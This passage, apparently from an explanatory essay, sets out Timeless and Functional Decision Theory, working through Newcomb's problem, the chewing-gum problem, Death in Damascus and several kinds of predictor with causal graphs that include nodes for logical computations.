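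Two other ways to repair the graph work less well. An arrow from the Mongolian display to the Neptunian one would give the right probabilities, but it would also imply that tampering with the display in Mongolia would instantly change the one on Neptune. A double-headed arrow between the displays would avoid that implication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, such an arrow represents a common cause that the graph leaves out, so it only marks where a variable is missing. Yudkowsky adds that with such an arrow, we can no longer calculate the joint probabilities by multiplying one factor for each variable.

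The pattern of dependence between the variables also gives a reason to draw the arrows from the product to the displays and not the other way. Suppose you haven't inspected the Mongolian calculator, and that a faulty one might show any number. Before you see the display, learning whether the calculator is faulty gives you no information about the product. But if it shows 669,168 and you then work out that the product is 669,186, you learn that it is faulty. So the product and the state of the machine are independent until you see the display, and dependent afterwards. The encyclopedia's entry shows that, provided there are no hidden common causes, this kind of pattern fits only a graph in which both variables have arrows into the third, so in this respect the product behaves as a cause would.

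### Algorithms and computations

All of this assumes that the same computation always has the same output. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes a computation from an *algorithm*, which is a template for computations. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm. If we set X to 987 and supply 678 as the input, we get the computation 678 × 987, which has just one output.

If someone enters 679 into the calculator on Neptune, the two machines still run the same algorithm, but their displays will differ, and a single output node for both would give false predictions. Likewise, two runs of an agent's mind share a computation node only if they also have the same inputs. A person who chooses differently on Monday and Tuesday hasn't refuted the assumption, because she had different memories and saw different things on the two days.

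### Uncertainty, not a Platonic cause

Yudkowsky calls Oₚ the "Platonic output". The node stands for *our uncertainty* about the product, which is in our heads, not in Mongolia or on Neptune. Despite the name and the arrows, he does not mean that an abstract number makes both machines display it. He makes a similar point with a pair of matching socks. If you send one to Proxima Centauri and then see that the other is black, you know that the distant one is black too. Nothing has travelled faster than light, because only what you believe about the distant sock has changed.

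This is enough to justify using the node to calculate probabilities, even for someone who believes that abstract numbers don't exist. But we also use causal graphs to work out what would happen if someone intervened, and the new node can't be changed the way the old ones can. A technician with a soldering iron can change Cₘ, and so the Mongolian display, but nobody can make 678 × 987 equal 669,168.

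*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes this distinction for a player whose opponent is her twin. If we intervene on her policy by physically changing what her source code compiles to, only her decision can change. If we instead treat the policy as an abstract "logical" variable that both players depend on, intervening on it changes both decisions. A graph with such a variable is a *logical-causal* model, whereas Pearl's own notion of causation is physical. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept everything in the calculator example and still deny that Oₚ is a cause in the sense her theory uses.

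### Andy at seven and eight

The same device applies to Newcomb's problem. Andy is an uploaded mind, which means that a computer runs his thoughts as a program. At 7 a.m. the Predictor copies him. It simulates the copy facing the two boxes, and puts the million in the opaque box if the simulation takes only that one. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. We can assume that his thinking is deterministic and that the simulation receives exactly the inputs he will receive, so both runs carry out one computation. (Predictors that don't simulate exactly need a separate treatment.)

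Andy at 7 a.m. → Andy at 8 a.m. → Andy's choice → payoff

Andy at 7 a.m. → copy → simulated choice → opaque box → payoff

output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice

output of Andy's computation → simulated choice

Andy's state at 7 a.m. corresponds to the factory, the two running programs to the calculators, and the two choices to the displays. No arrow connects Andy's choice and the box. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, another early piece on the theory, explains that the player's act and the Predictor's earlier act are both "logical-causal descendants" of the computation. The output doesn't occur at any particular time, so it doesn't matter that Andy decides an hour after the Predictor copied him. This avoids Spohn's problem with timing, but it requires arrows that don't represent physical causes.

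Suppose an observer, Olga, has read every line of the file that stores Andy's mind at 7 a.m. She hasn't run it, so she is unsure what he will do and gives a 60% chance to his taking one box. The standard causal graph attributes the whole correlation between the choice and the box to Andy's earlier state. Olga already knows that state, so on the standard graph nothing should connect them any longer:

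| | Without the computation node | With the computation node |
|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 36% | 60% |
| One box, empty | 24% | 0% |
| Both boxes, full | 24% | 0% |
| Both boxes, empty | 16% | 40% |

The Predictor copies and runs the same program that Olga has read. With the node in the graph, she expects the Predictor always to be right, whereas without it she would expect the Predictor to be right only 52% of the time.

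Andy can use the same graph. He too could read his file at 7 a.m. and not know what he will choose, because he can find out only by finishing his deliberation, which is how he runs the computation. His estimate of the output may differ from Olga's 60%, just as two people may disagree about the product of two large numbers. But they can agree on every node and arrow, and neither has to describe Andy as outside the world. The graph is therefore compatible with a grand-system view, and it needs only one variable for the result of Andy's thinking.

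It also answers one form of the tickle defence, Eells's claim that an agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires screens off her choice from the prediction. This claim is false for Andy. Even if he knows his entire starting state, he still learns what is in the opaque box from his choice, because it reveals the output of a computation that the Predictor has also run. Eells could rightly reply that an agent who has finished deliberating knows that output too, so her act gives her no new information, but by then she has already made her decision.

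The new node makes no such difference in the chewing-gum problem. The gene affects what the agent wants, and her wants are part of the state from which her computation starts. The output of the computation has an arrow to her chewing but none to the gene. If she can observe her own wants, the tickle defence works as before. The two problems now have graphs of different shapes, although their standard graphs had the same shape.

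### What the graph leaves open

The equations don't determine what probabilities to assign to a computation's possible outputs. The even odds in the calculator example came from a remark about two candidate answers, and checking the last digits was enough to change them. More generally, a limited reasoner needs some probability for an unproved mathematical claim, but it isn't clear which, and Altair lists this as an open problem. The ordinary rules of probability are little help, because they assign probability 1 to every tautology, however long it would take to recognise it as one. They also don't explain where Olga's 60% should come from.

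To add nodes for shared computations to a large graph, Altair suggests that the reasoner find every node that is the result of a calculation, group those that result from the same calculation, and give each group a common parent. He says that no algorithm yet does this. Writing one would require specifying what makes two processes the same computation, which is easy for two calculators of the same model and harder for two people who think alike.

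Different computations can also be related. A node for 678 × 987 and another for twice that product can't have independent error terms, since anyone who learns that the first is 669,186 can quickly work out that the second is 1,338,372. A graph that leaves out this connection violates the Markov condition for much the same reason as before. One more node or arrow would fix this case, but mathematics contains endless connections of this kind, and Yudkowsky's equations give no general rule for which ones to include.

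Altair asks where logical uncertainty stops. If the universe is deterministic, even the fall of a die follows from earlier conditions and the laws of physics. A reasoner who knew both would be uncertain about the die only because she hadn't done the calculation. To draw the graph, the modeller has to decide which uncertainties to treat as chance and which as unfinished calculation, and the graph provides no rule for deciding.

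Finally, decision theories can recommend different acts from the same graph and probabilities. Suppose Andy agrees with Olga that there is a 60% chance that his computation results in one-boxing. If he follows EDT, he conditions on each choice. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so he takes one. If he follows CDT, he intervenes on his physical choice at 8 a.m., which deletes every arrow into it, including the one from the computation node. The opaque box remains 60% likely to be full, so taking one box is worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $601,000, and he takes both. TDT intervenes on the computation node instead.

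## Choosing the output of one's own computation

TDT's intervention on the computation node leaves its outgoing arrows in place, so it changes both Andy's choice and the simulated one. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky writes that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she implements, including its output in every other run or simulation.

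### The rule and its formal status

The same post gives a formula. The agent returns the act *a* with the highest value of

Σ *u(x)* · P(this computation yields *a* □→ *x*, given the rest of the universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *x*. The symbol □→ means "if the first thing were so, the second would be", and Yudkowsky defines it by surgery on a causal graph. TDT uses the same surgery as CDT but applies it to the node for the computation's output, so it replaces P(*x* given do(*a*)) with P(*x* given do(output = *a*)).

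To apply the rule, the agent draws a graph with a node for each relevant computation whose result she doesn't know, including her own. She fills in what she knows about the starting state of her deliberation, then sets her output to each available act in turn and compares the results. Filling in the starting state accounts for influences such as her upbringing. According to Yudkowsky, her upbringing helps determine *which* person is deciding, but the decision is still up to that person.

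The words "this computation" require the program to refer to itself. Yudkowsky proposes to do this with a "Gödelian diagonal", the technique the logician Kurt Gödel used to construct a sentence about itself. If the agent tried to predict her own output by running a copy of her deliberation, the copy would have to run another copy, and so on without end. The formula avoids this because the agent assumes each possible output instead of calculating it. She only needs to work out what would follow from "one box" and from "both boxes", and comparing the two then produces her actual output.

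Yudkowsky's 2010 paper is less exact than the post, describing the rule only in words: choose the output with the highest expected utility "conditional upon" the computation's returning it. He postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add further steps, and the paper ends without it. But the 2009 formula takes the graph as given, and Yudkowsky admits that he has no complete method for drawing graphs in which computations depend on one another. He says CDT is worse off because it doesn't explain where its counterfactuals, its claims about what would happen under each act, come from. That is unfair to causal theorists who use Pearl's graphs, since they can also calculate their counterfactuals once someone has supplied the graph.

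*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes more precisely what the agent chooses. In FDT, the successor to TDT, the agent treats her decision process as a fixed mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. She asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" rather than what would happen if she reasoned by some other method.

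The newer version has had little success among academic philosophers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher who refereed the paper reports that he recommended major revisions, but that the journal rejected it, having already put it through one such round. He also thinks the theory is wrong.

### Andy takes one box

Andy starts with the graph that contains the computation node. His file at 7 a.m., the $1,000 in the clear box and the Predictor's rule for filling the other box are fixed.

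If the output is "one box", the simulated Andy takes only the opaque box, so the Predictor fills it. Andy also takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. If the output is "both boxes", the simulated Andy takes both, so the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty and Andy gets $1,000. The computation compares the two sums and returns "one box".

Andy's earlier estimate of what he would do doesn't affect the values TDT calculates, because a TDT agent replaces the estimate of the computation's output with each possible output in turn. For a causal agent, the estimate affects how much each act seems to be worth.

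In this account, the output leads to the contents of the box through an ordinary run of the program at 7 a.m., so no influence travels back from 8 a.m. A causal theorist will object that Andy controls only the later run, since the earlier one is over. Yudkowsky agrees that neither run causes the other, but he denies that this lets Andy imagine them reaching different conclusions.

### Chewing the gum

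In the chewing-gum problem, no arrow runs from the output of the agent's computation to the gene. When she sets the output first to "chew" and then to "abstain", she therefore keeps the same probability *g* that she carries it. From the death rates in Yudkowsky's second study, her risks are

- chew: 0.89*g* + 0.08(1 − *g*)
- abstain: 0.99*g* + 0.11(1 − *g*)

Abstaining is riskier by 0.03 + 0.07*g*, which is positive for every possible *g*:

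| Chance that she carries the gene | Risk if she chews | Risk if she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 55.0% |
| 90% | 80.9% | 90.2% |

At even odds she gets the same figures as a causal agent, 48.5% for chewing and 55% for abstaining, so she chews. Simple EDT goes wrong by taking its two figures from different rows. Chewing has the lower figure only when both come from the same row.

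TDT thus recommends taking one box and chewing gum, as Yudkowsky wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why the two problems are treated differently with a case similar to the gum problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. A predictor acts on an accurate model of the agent, but a lesion doesn't model anyone, so its connection with smoking is only statistical. When an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, she therefore keeps the lesion fixed but lets the prediction change with her choice.

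### Does the gum separate TDT from EDT?

A more careful evidential agent also chews gum. According to the tickle defence, her craving for gum already gives her all the evidence about the gene that her choice could provide. Suppose the craving raises her estimate that she carries the gene from 50% to 90%. She then compares the two figures in the last row of the table, 80.9% and 90.2%, and takes the gum. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a version of EDT can reach the causal answer this way, but add that the same version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

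If Andy's graph contains a node for his own computation, he takes one box in Newcomb's problem even if he follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and knows his whole starting state. With the same kind of node, an equally well-informed EDT agent still chews the gum in the chewing-gum problem. EDT then gives both answers that timeless decision theory (TDT) was designed to give, without intervening on anything. The two problems therefore support putting the computation in the graph more than they support TDT's way of choosing.

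The evidential agent needs to know herself well. If she can't detect the craving, chewing is still evidence of the gene, and she abstains. An agent who follows the 2009 formula chews anyway, because the surgery cuts any unnoticed influence on the output.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case that separates the theories more sharply. A program that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost the program $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and uses the program's source code to predict perfectly whether it would pay her $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The message explains this arrangement and asks for the money.

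An evidential program that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It pays. But paying has no effect on whether a scandal has occurred, and programs that pay do much worse on average:

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that would pay | no message, loses $150 million | message, loses $100 million | $100.2 million |
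| Program that would refuse | message, loses $150 million | no message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

Soares and Fallenstein say that Eells's defence doesn't apply here. The reason is probably the same as in Andy's case. However well the program knows its own beliefs and desires, it doesn't know its answer until it has finished deliberating, and the message has made that answer evidence about the scandal.

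This case also shows why it matters whether TDT conditions on the output or intervenes on it. In Andy's graph, nothing leads into the output node, so the two operations give the same probabilities, and the difference in wording between the 2009 post and the 2010 paper doesn't matter there. In this case, the researcher's message depends on both the scandal and the program's output. The scandal and the output are independent until the message arrives and dependent afterwards, like the product and the state of the uninspected calculator before and after you see the display.

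A program that *conditions* on its output after reading the message still finds that paying implies no scandal, so it pays. A program that *intervenes* on its output uses the message to revise its probability of a scandal, then uses that same probability for both answers. Paying then only adds a cost, so the program refuses. If "conditional upon" means ordinary conditional probability, TDT is a form of EDT applied to outputs instead of acts. In his abstract, Yudkowsky calls the theory an extension of causal decision networks, which favours the intervention reading but doesn't settle the question, as the missing algorithm would have.

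Soares and Fallenstein describe another problem with conditioning. Suppose an agent is almost certain to choose badly, and will choose well only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware. Given that it chooses the better act, the agent has been damaged and would pay a large sum for a reset. An evidential agent may therefore reject the better act because of a fault that the act doesn't cause. If the agent instead supposes that its computation returned the better act, it has no reason to assume that the hardware failed.

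### Four arguments for TDT's counterfactuals

Yudkowsky gives four arguments for TDT's way of working out what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. He claims that its counterfactuals are more open to testing, contain no visible contradiction, and don't require an agent to treat herself as a special case, and that agents who use them get better results.

At first sight, testing these claims favours one-boxers. Andy says that if he took one box he would get a million dollars, and he can test this by taking one box. Bob, the causal theorist who watched a thousand games, says that if he took one box he would get nothing, but he never tests this because he always takes both. If he took one box on an impulse that the Predictor had foreseen, he would find the million dollars in it.

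But Bob can answer that his claim was about a different game, one in which the Predictor expected him to take both boxes. He can add that since the box was full this time, he would have left with $1,001,000 if he had taken both. No experiment can refute this, because nobody can play the same game twice with different choices. Yudkowsky admits that EDT, CDT and TDT are all unfalsifiable in this sense. Experiments can still test a graph, and the Predictor's success with players like Andy is good evidence for the computation node. But a causal theorist can accept the node and still intervene on the physical act.

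The argument from contradiction is that a causal agent has to imagine something impossible. When a causal agent in Andy's position compares his options, he holds the simulated choice fixed and varies his own. In at least one of the two cases he imagines, the same computation has returned "one box" at 7 a.m. and "both boxes" at 8 a.m. He can see that this is impossible even if he doesn't know which answer the computation gives. Soares and Fallenstein make the same objection to CDT in a game between identical deterministic programs, where a causal agent varies one program's move and holds the other's fixed.

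One of TDT's two suppositions is false as well, because Andy's computation returns only one of the outputs he considers, but here Andy can't tell which supposition is false until he finishes deliberating. This advantage depends on his ignorance, since an observer who had already run his file would see the contradiction. It therefore suggests that an agent who is still deciding can use TDT's suppositions, but leaves open whether they have a definite meaning.

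A causal theorist can also escape the contradiction by supposing that something outside Andy's reasoning moves his hand at 8 a.m. The computation then returns the same answer in both runs, and the hand fails to carry it out. This account is coherent and close to what Pearl means by an intervention. But it describes what would happen to Andy if he malfunctioned, and he wants to know what to conclude. Of the four arguments, this one bears most directly on the dispute between CDT and TDT.

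The complaint about special treatment is weaker, for the reason Bob gave earlier. A causal agent can condition when she predicts and intervene when she chooses, and she can apply both methods to everyone. TDT does bring predicting and choosing closer together. Olga, who has read Andy's file, expects a full box when she learns that his computation returned "one box", and Andy expects a full box when he sets the output to "one box". In the gum problem, predicting and choosing can still give different results. A stranger who sees someone chewing should think it more likely that the chewer has the gene, but a chewer who follows TDT doesn't revise her own chances of having it while she compares her options. The difference disappears only if the stranger knows as much about the chewer's starting state as she does. TDT therefore also needs a distinction between predicting and choosing, so needing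 one can't be a fault in CDT alone.

An agent who follows TDT gets $1,000,000 from the Predictor, while a causal agent gets $1,000. If she has a 50% chance of having the gene, her risk of death is 6.5 percentage points lower than a simple evidential agent's. Yudkowsky claimed in the 2009 post that the theory, correctly set up, would solve 95% of the problems of this type that he had seen in the literature. Two-boxers deny that winnings measure rationality, but even by that measure, TDT doesn't always do best.

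A reader's comment under the post describes an exception. Several programs that follow TDT play a game in pairs. If both players cooperate, each gets 5 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. You submit one more program, and the others can read its code but can't tell whether they are playing against it or against one another.

Suppose you submit a CDT program, which always defects. Each TDT program assigns a probability of ½ to facing yours and ½ to facing another TDT program, which will make the same choice it does. If it cooperates, it expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 points. If it defects, either opponent will defect too, so it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and your program gets 6 points. If you had submitted a TDT program, every program would have cooperated and yours would have got 5.

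Yudkowsky replied that his claim covered only problems in which the payoff depends on what an agent decides and not on the algorithm it uses to decide. Here the other programs react to how your program's choice depends on theirs, so submitting a different algorithm changes the game. He also suggested that TDT programs might refuse to cooperate at all if someone submitted a CDT program, to remove the incentive to submit one, but he called the question of who acts first an open problem. His reply is consistent with the formula, which he never claimed would win every game. However, the argument that TDT gets better results then holds only for a restricted class of problems, and a critic can fairly ask why that class is the one that matters.

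### What each theory varies and holds fixed

The table compares simple EDT, CDT and TDT as the 2009 formula defines it. The last three rows show what happens to the fact the agent cares about as she moves from one option to the other.

| | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent varies | the news that she performs an act | her physical act | the output of her computation |
| What changes with it | everything the act is evidence about | only what the act causes | whatever depends on the output, including exact simulations of her |
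| What she holds fixed | only what the act is no evidence about | everything the act can't cause | her starting state, and everything else that doesn't depend on the output |
| Newcomb's problem | prediction changes: one box | prediction fixed: both boxes | prediction changes: one box |
| Chewing gum | chance of the gene changes: abstain | chance of the gene fixed: chew | chance of the gene fixed: chew |
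| The researcher's message | chance of a scandal changes: pay | chance of a scandal fixed: refuse | chance of a scandal fixed: refuse |

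## How the theory treats predictors

TDT recommends one-boxing because the player's computation is linked to the Predictor's forecast. For Andy the link is perfect, since the Predictor runs an exact copy of him. But a Predictor could use many other methods, and TDT's advice can depend on which one it uses.

### Shortcuts that give the same answer

Yudkowsky uses a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. A teacher tells him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, expecting this to take a while, but Gauss sees at once that the answer is 5,050. In the usual telling, he notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make fifty pairs that each add up to 101. His method shares few steps with the teacher's but must give the same result.

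A Predictor could take the same kind of shortcut with Andy by leaving out any part of his thinking that it can prove never affects his answer. The shorter program then returns "one box" if and only if Andy's own program does. The two results must have the same probability, so Yudkowsky represents them with a single node, and TDT treats this Predictor like one that runs a full simulation.

Often no such proof is available. Yudkowsky imagines that the real Andy is in a room with green walls, and that the Predictor simulates him a million times in rooms of other colours. If 999 in every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, the Predictor can be about 99.9% confident that the real one will too, provided that Andy doesn't know that green marks the real room. If tiny disturbances made 30% of them choose differently, the Predictor would do much worse. Yudkowsky doubts that many people's choices are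 so easily changed. Even people who argue at length that such disturbances make prediction impossible probably have firm enough opinions about Newcomb's problem to be easy to predict.

### Predictors that sometimes err

A forecast that occasionally differs from Andy's output can't share a node with it. But giving it a separate, unconnected node would make the two independent, and an observer who saw Andy take one box would then learn nothing about what was in it. Yudkowsky therefore draws an arrow:

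output of Andy's computation → prediction → opaque box

The arrow points from Andy's computation to the Predictor's forecast because changing the computation would change the forecast, but not vice versa. The arrow comes with a probability for each forecast given each output of the computation.

Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". Someone who knows the first event in a chain of physical causes may still be unsure about the last, but in a chain of logical implications, knowing the first statement is enough to prove the last. Causal graphs are designed for physical causes, but the relation between a program and a rough model of it involves both kinds of chain. He says he would give up the arrow if someone found a case where it led an agent to imagine a world she could tell was inconsistent.

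With the arrow in place, we can work out how accurate the Predictor has to be. Let *p* be its chance of being right, and suppose this is the same for both outputs:

- one box: *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000 = (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is worth more if *p* × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which simplifies to 2*p* > 1.001. The Predictor therefore only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

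*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* points out that real predictors are unlikely to be equally accurate about everyone. Let *a* be the chance of a correct forecast if the output is "one box", and *b* the chance if it is "both boxes". One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if *a* + *b* is more than 100.1%. A Predictor that fills the box for everybody is right about all one-boxers and no two-boxers, so *a* + *b* is exactly 100% and the player should take both. If 95% of past players took one box, this Predictor would have a 95% success rate, so a high overall success rate isn't enough to justify one-boxing. In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, the Predictor can't be filling the box for everybody, because some of the thousand earlier players took both boxes and it was right about them too.

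Equivalently, changing the output from "both boxes" to "one box" must raise the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, because the $1,000 the player gives up is 0.1% of the $1 million.

### Predictors that read a trait

In TDT, the correlation between the player's choice and the prediction counts only to the extent that it runs through the player's computation. Suppose half the population carries a gene, 95% of carriers take one box, and 95% of non-carriers take both. The Predictor tests each player's DNA and puts the million in the box for carriers only. The player knows all this but doesn't know whether she carries the gene.

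gene → DNA test → opaque box

gene → choice

This Predictor is right 95% of the time about both kinds of player. An agent who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence about the gene. She values taking one box at 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000 and taking both boxes at 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000, so she takes one box. An agent who follows TDT treats this gene like the one in the chewing-gum problem and uses the same 50% chance of being a carrier for both outputs. She values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both boxes at $501,000, so she takes both.

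| How the Predictor works | Chance of a full box if the output is "one box" | Chance if the output is "both boxes" | TDT | Simple EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation or provable shortcut | 100% | 0% | one box | one box |
| Model of her reasoning, 99% accurate | 99% | 1% | one box | one box |
| DNA test | 50% | 50% | both boxes | one box |

The two theories differ about the DNA test only because the player can't observe the gene or detect its influence on her. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a predictor that looks only at eye colour, having found that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed agent who follows FDT and knows the method also takes both. An EDT agent would too, because she already knows her eye colour and learns nothing more about the box from her choice.

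Standard versions of Newcomb's problem often don't specify the Predictor's method. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* quotes a version by the philosopher Sobel in which the Predictor is a psychologist. He may know about a gene that determines the player's choice, or he may have studied her childhood or her responses to inkblots. Simple EDT and CDT can each give an answer to this version as it stands, but TDT requires more information.

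### Does the answer depend on a hidden detail?

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects to FDT on the grounds that a predictor need not run the player's algorithm, and the objection applies equally to TDT. The predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It might know how the player has behaved in the past, or paint the clear box her favourite colour so that she finds it hard to leave behind. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are similar, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory. He reports that Abram Demski suggested accepting this result, and replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its forecast.

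This is correct about one popular argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers leave rich. They leave just as rich when the Predictor uses a DNA test. A defender of TDT therefore can't rely on that argument alone and needs the claim that one computation can't return two different answers, which applies to fewer predictors.

Still, the objection changes TDT's advice less than it seems to. A player who doesn't know the Predictor's method can give some probability *w* to it having tracked her computation perfectly, and the rest to it having read a trait. Yudkowsky allows for this with an extra variable that selects between possible predictors. Taking one box then has an expected gain of *w* × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so she should do it if *w* is above 0.1%. To two-box against Sobel's psychologist, she would have to be almost certain that he relied only on traits. This reply is weaker when the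 clear box holds more money. If it held $500,000, *w* would have to be above 50% for her to take one box.

A trait may also predict people's choices because people with the trait reason alike. Suppose 90% of Scots take one box, and two-thirds of those reason just as the player does. If their shared computation had returned "both boxes", only 30% of Scots would have taken one box, and a predictor that relied on their record would have left her box empty. TDT therefore recommends taking one box, even though nobody has modelled her individually. If hardly anyone reasons as she does, her output makes no difference to the record, and TDT recommends taking both.

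MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. In his example, a brain lesion causes both one-boxing and a full box, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. If another agent instead sees the lesion and fills the box because the lesion will cause one-boxing, he expects FDT's defenders to switch to one-boxing. He asks why the agent's involvement should matter so much, particularly if the agent barely understands what it is doing. He also imagines making the lesion gradually more like a Predictor, so that at some point a tiny physical change would have to reverse the advice.

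A defender need not switch in the case of the agent who looks at the lesion, because that agent is still reading a trait that doesn't depend on the output of the player's computation. In the gradual series, the probabilities on Yudkowsky's arrow can change gradually too. The advice reverses when the prediction's dependence on the output passes 0.1 percentage points, but the two choices are worth the same there. CDT's advice can also change this abruptly. It recommends taking both boxes if the Predictor fills the opaque one a second before the choice, and one box if the Predictor watches the choice and fills it a second later.

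It is harder to say how much a given prediction depends on the output. Levinstein and Soares say that a predictor may simply look the player up in an appointment book, and that if the book is reliable, its entries depend on her decision procedure. But the eye-colour test is also reliable, and they say that it does not depend on her procedure. The difference must be that the book would still have been right if she had decided differently, whereas the test would have been wrong. The theory is supposed to explain claims of this kind, but they acknowledge that it cannot yet fully do so. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) also grants that FDT may be underdefined, but argues that more precisely defined variants can achieve what it was meant to.

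### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a problem in which the prediction works against the player whatever she does. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death, a perfect predictor, predicted yesterday where she would be and committed to going there. She dies if they are in the same city, and she values survival at $1,000.

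| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee | $999 | −$1 |

A causal agent who is sure she will stay concludes that Death is in Damascus, so fleeing looks better. If she is then sure she will flee, staying looks better. James Joyce deals with this by adapting Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent keeps revising her beliefs about her own act. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so she becomes more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. If *s* is her probability of staying, the process stops when

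1,000(1 − *s*) = 1,000*s* − 1

which gives *s* = 50.05%. (This is also the break-even accuracy in Newcomb's problem, because $1 is the same fraction of $1,000 as $1,000 is of $1,000,000.) At that point, each option seems to be worth $499.50, although she knows that she will die either way. Joyce says that she may do either. Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory tells her only what to believe.

An agent who follows FDT draws arrows from the output of her computation to both her own location and Death's. If the output is "stay", she dies in Damascus and gets $0. If it is "flee", she dies in Aleppo and gets −$1. So she stays. Her choice is stable because it doesn't depend on how likely she thought she was to stay, but it saves her at most a dollar.

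Arif Ahmed's variant has higher stakes. Travel to Aleppo is free, and for $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin to choose the city for her. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. She is certain to die without it and has an even chance of living with it. If survival is worth $1,000, an FDT agent compares $0 with ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and buys the coin, as does an EDT agent. A causal agent holds Death's location fixed, so at least one of staying and fleeing always seems to her to be worth $500 or more. She refuses the coin because it is worth only $499 to her. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would refuse it in practice.

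In *Dicing with death*, CDT runs into further difficulty when Death can also foresee how the agent will resolve her indecision. CDT then allows neither a choice nor a stable state of indecision, which the post concedes is "a little awkward".

Levinstein and Soares add a case in which the best option is causally dominated. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, or $500 after the fee. Surviving there is worth −$1. For a causal agent, at least one city is better than Olympus wherever Death is, and if she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, both cities have a higher expected value than Olympus. However, if Death is in one of the cities, going to that city is worth $0.

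In those columns, even $0 beats the −$1 she would get on Olympus, so each city dominates the mountain. A causal agent therefore goes to one of the cities and dies with nothing, whereas an FDT agent climbs Olympus and gets $500. This example is less likely than the coin to persuade a two-boxer, who has already accepted the same dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

### A causal agent who may be the simulation

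A causal agent can also one-box without giving up CDT. If the Predictor simulates her exactly, the simulated player has the same thoughts and sees the same boxes, so the agent can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice does cause the Predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

Let *r* be the probability she gives to being the simulation, and suppose she wants the original to end up with as much money as possible. In the simulation, choosing one box gains the original $1,000,000. Outside it, choosing one box loses $1,000. She should take one box if

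*r* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *r*) × $1,000

which holds if *r* is above about 0.1%. With one original and one simulation, she might set *r* at one half, and one-boxing then comes out ahead by $499,500.

This argument needs more assumptions than TDT does. The simulation has to be detailed enough for the agent to take seriously that she might be in it, and a Predictor that uses a shortcut like Gauss's may not simulate anyone she could be. She also has to care about the original's money. If she cares only about what she herself receives, and the simulation ends as soon as it has chosen, then only the case in which she is the original matters to her, and she takes both boxes.

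The possibility of being a simulation does not make CDT agree with TDT in general. Suppose Death predicts by simulation, and the woman in Damascus thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the simulated copy. Under CDT, she still holds the other run's choice fixed while she varies her own. If she expects the other run to stay, she prefers to flee, because fleeing saves her if she is the original and sends Death to the wrong city if she is the copy. Her beliefs settle at a 50.025% chance of staying instead of 50.05%, so she is still undecided.

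### Predictors inside the world they predict

On a grand-system view, the Predictor is also part of the universe, which limits what it can predict. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish between an external predictor, which observes a deterministic universe from outside, and an embedded predictor, which is part of that universe. Given the laws and the initial state, an external predictor can in principle forecast everything, but an embedded one can't, even with unlimited computing power.

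Their proof uses a machine that must choose 0 or 1. The predictor must write down its forecast *P* of the machine's act *A* at a set time beforehand, and the machine sees the forecast and does the opposite. A correct forecast requires *P* = *A*, but the machine ensures that *A* = not-*P*, so *P* would have to equal not-*P*, which is impossible. A simple program is enough to build such a machine. A contrary person who orders coffee on hearing that she will order tea works the same way.

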